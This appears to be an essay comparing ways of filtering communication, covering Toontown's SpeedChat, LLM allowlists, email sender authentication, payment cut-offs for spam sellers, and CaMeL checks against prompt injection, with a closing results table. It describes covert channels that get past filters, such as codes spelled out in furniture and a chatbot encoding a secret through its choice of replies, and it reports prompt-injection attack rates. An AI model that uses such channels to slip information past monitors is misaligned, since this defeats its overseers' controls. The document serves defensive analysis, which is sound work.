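Around 1996, Disney was planning HercWorld, an online game for children, and asked a company that designed virtual worlds for advice. Randy Farmer, one of the company's founders, tells the story in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown’s SpeedChat (or BlockChat™ from Disney finally arrives)* (2007). Disney's standard was that no child would be harassed, even if the child didn't realize it. Farmer's team said that no word filter could meet this standard, and someone suggested letting children build sentences from a short list of safe words.

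Disney's project manager replied that his previous employer had already tried this in KA-Worlds, a project that linked children in hospitals. The developers had spent several weeks building menus that offered only grammatical words and harmless nouns, such as animals and cars. Within minutes, the first 14-year-old boy to test the menus had produced "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny." The developers then dropped the idea. Farmer heard this second-hand and published it about 11 years later, so the details may have shifted, but such a design would fail because nobody can check every sentence the approved words can form. If a sentence has eight slots with 30 choices each, the menus allow 30⁸ sentences, or about 656 billion.

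Disney's later game Toontown, which launched in 2003, instead had players pick whole sentences from a menu called SpeedChat, which changed with what they were doing in the game. The designers could read everything on the menu, and according to Goslin (2004), in *Postmortem*, the worst thing one player could say to another was "You stink!" Mine, Shochet and Hughston (2003), in *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million*, had expected players to find the menu too restrictive, but they report that most of the feedback was positive, partly because beginners didn't have to type, spell or learn gaming jargon.

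Toontown did let players type their own character names. The team kept adding bad words and euphemisms to a filter, and players kept getting around it, until Goslin and his colleagues gave up and had a person approve every name. To reduce that expense, they also offered a generator that combined ready-made parts into names like "Dippy Funnycorn". It could produce several million names, too many to check one by one. It presumably caused less trouble than the KA-Worlds menus because silly names, unlike nouns and verbs, can't easily describe an act.

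### Messages in furniture

Toontown also let friends type freely to each other if one gave the other a secret code. Players were supposed to share the code by telephone, email or word of mouth, so that children would chat only with people they already knew. Each code could be used only once and expired after 48 hours, and the game limited how many such friends a player could have. Mine and colleagues wrote that players had no way to swap codes inside the game, and Goslin wrote that a finite set of sentences made it impossible to pass on personal information.

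Then Disney gave players houses with movable furniture. According to Habitat Chronicles, a player would invite a stranger home and arrange the furniture in the shape of a "4". The stranger wrote down the number and picked "Okay" from the menu, and the host rearranged the furniture to form the next character. In 1996, when a HercWorld designer proposed letting children push stone blocks around, Farmer had already predicted that they would use the blocks to spell out swear words and phone numbers.

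Two players can also send a code through a finite menu of sentences if they have numbered the sentences in the same way. Strangers have no shared numbering and can't use the menu to agree on one, but they can arrange chairs into a "4" that anyone can read. The menu had blocked encoding and paraphrase in the text channel, and players moved to a channel that the designers weren't filtering.

Spelling out messages in furniture was much slower than typing. If each character took a minute to arrange, someone typing 30 words a minute could produce about 150 characters in the same time, so furniture would be too slow for conversation. But an eight-character code would take only eight minutes, well within the 48-hour limit, and the two players could then type to each other freely, subject only to a profanity filter and a log. Slowing a channel down therefore protects long messages better than short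 ones. The phone maker's launch date, one of 365 possibilities, would fit into two characters.

### Allowlists for language models

The phone maker could write 200 approved replies and restrict its chatbot to choosing among them. If none of the replies mentions unannounced phones, the chatbot will never show a customer "Falcon launches on 3 March" or any paraphrase of it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of design an "action selector". The model turns a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the last order or pointing to the password settings. Some actions can have blanks for the model to fill in. The results of the actions never go back to the model, which protects it against prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that the model will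 read.

A chatbot limited to an allowlist of replies can't help with anything its designers didn't foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and recommend an action selector for only two, a customer-service chatbot and an assistant that manages files. A general-purpose assistant has to write essays, translations and code that nobody has approved in advance, so an allowlist would remove most of its value.

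A fixed format is less restrictive than a fixed list. In another of their designs, a model reads each file in a folder and may answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A file with planted instructions can cause a wrong answer, but it can't make the model write anything else, so each answer carries at most one bit.

Even a chatbot limited to 200 approved replies can convey up to log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits per reply, so two replies are enough to encode the launch date, which takes 8.5 bits. The chatbot can leak the date this way only if it knows the date and lets it influence which replies it picks, so the company can prevent the leak by never giving it the date. Developers can't take that precaution with dangerous knowledge that a model has already picked up in training.

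### From words to senders

Spammers can reword a message for nothing, but they have to send it from somewhere. Email providers therefore check whether a message really comes from the domain it names, such as example.com. They use three standards:

- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that only the owner can produce.
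- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed, and tells the provider what to do with messages that fail.

Gmail has required all three standards since February 2024 from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. A sender who reaches that volume even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. In November 2025, Google began to reject more of the mail that breaks its rules. Outlook.com has the same threshold and requires the same three standards, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

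Authentication gives the provider a domain name to attach complaints to, but it doesn't prove that a message is wanted, because a spammer can register a domain and set up all three standards correctly. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports on 5,000 messages. Changing a few letters may fool a filter, but it won't stop recipients from reporting an advertisement they didn't want. Gmail also rates the reputation of each domain and each sending address, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*.

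A spammer who wants to send a million messages a day could stay under the bulk threshold by spreading them over a little more than 200 domains. At the 2011 bulk price of under $1 per domain, the domains would cost around $200. But new domains have no good reputation, and Google advises even honest senders to increase their volume gradually, so the spammer would have to wait or steal an established account.

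Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022. Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google's figures for the 2024 rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. They show a further 65% fall, or 265 billion fewer such messages that year. Both sets of figures cover all unauthenticated mail, including newsletters from badly configured servers, so they don't show how much spam the rules stopped.

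According to Kumaran, Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, but these figures cover all of its defences together. If both figures describe the same mail, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through. Google also still uses filters that read the text. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model trained on spam and scams helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before.

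### Three banks

Most spam is advertising, so the spammer also needs a way to get paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the whole business behind spam for medicines, counterfeit watches and bags, and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, grouped them by sales organisation, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

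One spam email advertising Viagra led to a domain registered in Russia, a name server in China, a web server in Brazil, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in India. A new domain cost less than a dollar and a seller could rent a new server on demand, but a new bank took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. The researchers didn't buy from every site, so this figure assumes that each organisation used the same bank for all its sites, as was nearly always true of the sites they bought from.

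They suggested cutting off the payments, and within a year brand owners were doing so. A brand owner would buy something from a site and report it to Visa or MasterCard, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales organisations for two years. With a handful of exceptions, a seller's account went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked how the organisation handled its next order:

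| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks, which was expensive because banks often held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. But the share that stopped selling was hardly higher after a complaint than without one. For medicines it was lower, at 13% after a complaint and 18% without one. For pirated software it was 38% against 18%, though the 38% was only six of 16 accounts.

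Other evidence suggests that the software campaign did far more damage than these percentages imply. One manufacturer pursued every organisation selling pirated software and every new account they opened. In late 2011, a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed, but at least two had survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it with no grounds to complain.

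Sellers of medicines had more room to adapt. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones to avoid trademark complaints. Others gave the bank the wrong code for their line of business. The share of pharmacy payments with the correct code fell from about 90% in 2010 to about 30% in the last two months of the study. Some sellers tried to screen out investigators by asking customers for photo identification, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through.

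Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee. This method only works when the offender needs money from strangers, so it wouldn't stop a Weibo user posting about a protest or an employee leaking a launch date.

### Accounts and limits for AI users

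A chatbot's closest equivalent of an authenticated sender is a user with a verified account. Phone verification for 200 accounts costs as little as $20 at British prices, which is too cheap to stop a determined user. If the operator instead required a $500 business registration for each account, 200 accounts would cost $100,000, and a limit of three blocked attempts per account would become a serious obstacle. Requiring registration would also exclude honest users who can't or won't identify themselves, so an operator might require it only for sensitive subjects.

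Reputation is harder to use for chatbots than for email. Gmail learns about spammers from recipients who report them, but a user who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot wanted it and won't report it. The operator has to detect misuse with its own filters, which again depend on reading the text. The operator can at least judge an account on months of conversations instead of a single reply. Reputation also works best against someone who needs to get many messages through, and a chatbot user may need only one answer.

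Neither measure stops a model that evades a filter without being asked to, because an honest customer with a verified account would still receive the secret.

### Checks at the point of action

When a model's output triggers an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, the operator can check the action instead of the words. CaMeL, a system for AI agents, does this as follows:

1. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. It never sees outside material such as web pages or incoming emails.
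2. A second model reads the outside material but can't take any actions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against the operator's rules.

Suppose the phone maker has an agent that writes to shops and can also open the launch plan. The company might have a rule that nothing derived from the plan may leave the company. Software enforcing that rule would block both "The parcel arrives on the third of March" and the plain sentence, because it checks where the text came from. It would also block an email that took only a harmless detail from the plan, such as a meeting room number.

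Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on groups of agents that give each other tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attacks without CaMeL and in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately. One agent could still pass outside material to another as part of its instructions, and the second agent would trust it. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels lowered the rate to 0.0%.

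The experiments ran with all rules about where data may go switched off, so the results show that planted text seldom changed what the agents did, but not how well a rule like the phone maker's would protect a secret. The system also made agents less useful, though the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. A better generator therefore loses less usefulness under this defence, but makes text filtering harder.

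Such a check misses attacks that its rules don't cover. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that fixing an agent's steps in advance doesn't stop planted text from changing the contents of an email the agent was already going to send. An operator can also ask a person to confirm each sensitive action, but the same researchers warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe ones.

### The designs compared

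The results in the table below can't be ranked against each other because the studies counted different things. A share of players who beat a game can't be converted into failures per million queries, and neither is much evidence about spam. Gandalf's players and Anthropic's paid testers also adapted to what they saw, while other studies used fixed test sets. Some false-positive rates come from ordinary traffic and others from test sets full of sensitive material. The safest comparisons are within one study, such as the attacks on agents with and without CaMeL. Entries marked "expected" or "calculated" come from reasoning about the design, not from a test.

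| Design | What it checks | What got past it | Best result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Exact words or strings | Encoding, paraphrase, coordination | Stops every listed form | Blocks innocent text, such as "Scunthorpe" |
| Word list with normalisation | Letters after conversion | Swapped letters; paraphrase and coordination (expected) | One entry covers 5 million spellings (calculated) | Confuses words such as "fail" and "fall" |
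| Disguise detector | Odd spellings | Some rearranged syllables; paraphrase (expected) | F1 score of 0.88 | Flags harmless slang |
| Typo-tolerant classifier (RETVec) | Characters | Heavy respelling, paraphrase (expected) | Gmail's spam detection up 38% | None reported: false positives and computing both fell |
| Word-weight spam filter | Words | Added harmless words | Retraining restored detection | Constant retraining |
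| Copying filter (MemFree) | Runs of ten tokens | Near-copies | Exact copies cut from over 12,000 to 4 | Blocks common phrases and titles |
| Blending with a safe model | Token probabilities | Paraphrased facts (expected) | Met its copying target in all six pairs | About 10% slower in one pair |
| Euphemism detector | Words around a suspect word | Codes used only once (expected) | 70% of top ten suspects correct, for sexual terms | Up to 64 of 100 suspected drug terms wrong |
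| Streaming language-model filter | The unfinished reply | Replies that make sense only with the prompt | Cleared 98% of harmless replies | One call per chunk; 7.4% false positives in another study |
| Rewriting warden | The whole message, which it rewords | Codes in the content (expected) | Not measured | Introduces errors; needs a fluent model |
| Leakage limit | What a series of replies reveals | Nothing, if the operator can calculate leakage | A proof, but no practical test | 99 of 100 questions unanswered (calculated) |
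| Combined checks in Gandalf | Prompt and reply | Persistent players | 2.9% of players who reached it won | Shorter answers |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Each text alone | Scattered requests, coordination | 18.7 serious failures per million queries | 0.073% of traffic refused; about 24% more computing |
| Exchange classifier, alone or in a cascade | Prompt and reply together | A few universal jailbreaks | 8.8 serious failures per million queries | Under 0.04% refused; 28% to 150% of the separate pair's computing |
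| Probe, then exchange classifier | Activations, then both texts | One serious failure | 5.1 serious failures per million queries | 0.05% refused; 3.5% of the separate pair's computing |
| Gemini prompt probe | Activations on the prompt | 42% of requests reworded as stories | Missed 3% of attacks in long prompts | 1.2% of harmless long prompts flagged |
| Limit on tries | Blocks per account or session | New accounts (calculated) | Would have stopped 75% of unrecognised Gandalf attacks | Closes some innocent accounts |
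| Fixed menu | Nothing, as people approve it beforehand | Codes in furniture | Worst possible sentence was "You stink!" | No free conversation |
| Sender checks | Domain, volume, complaints | New or stolen senders (expected) | Unauthenticated mail to Gmail users down 75% | Rejects badly configured honest senders |
| Payment cut-off | Card payments | New banks, false business codes, generic drugs | Most pirated-software sellers closed | Repeated test purchases; works only against sellers |
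| Check at the point of action (CaMeL) | Planned steps and origin of data | Data passed between agents as instructions | Successful attacks cut from 12.9% to 0.0% | Some loss of usefulness |
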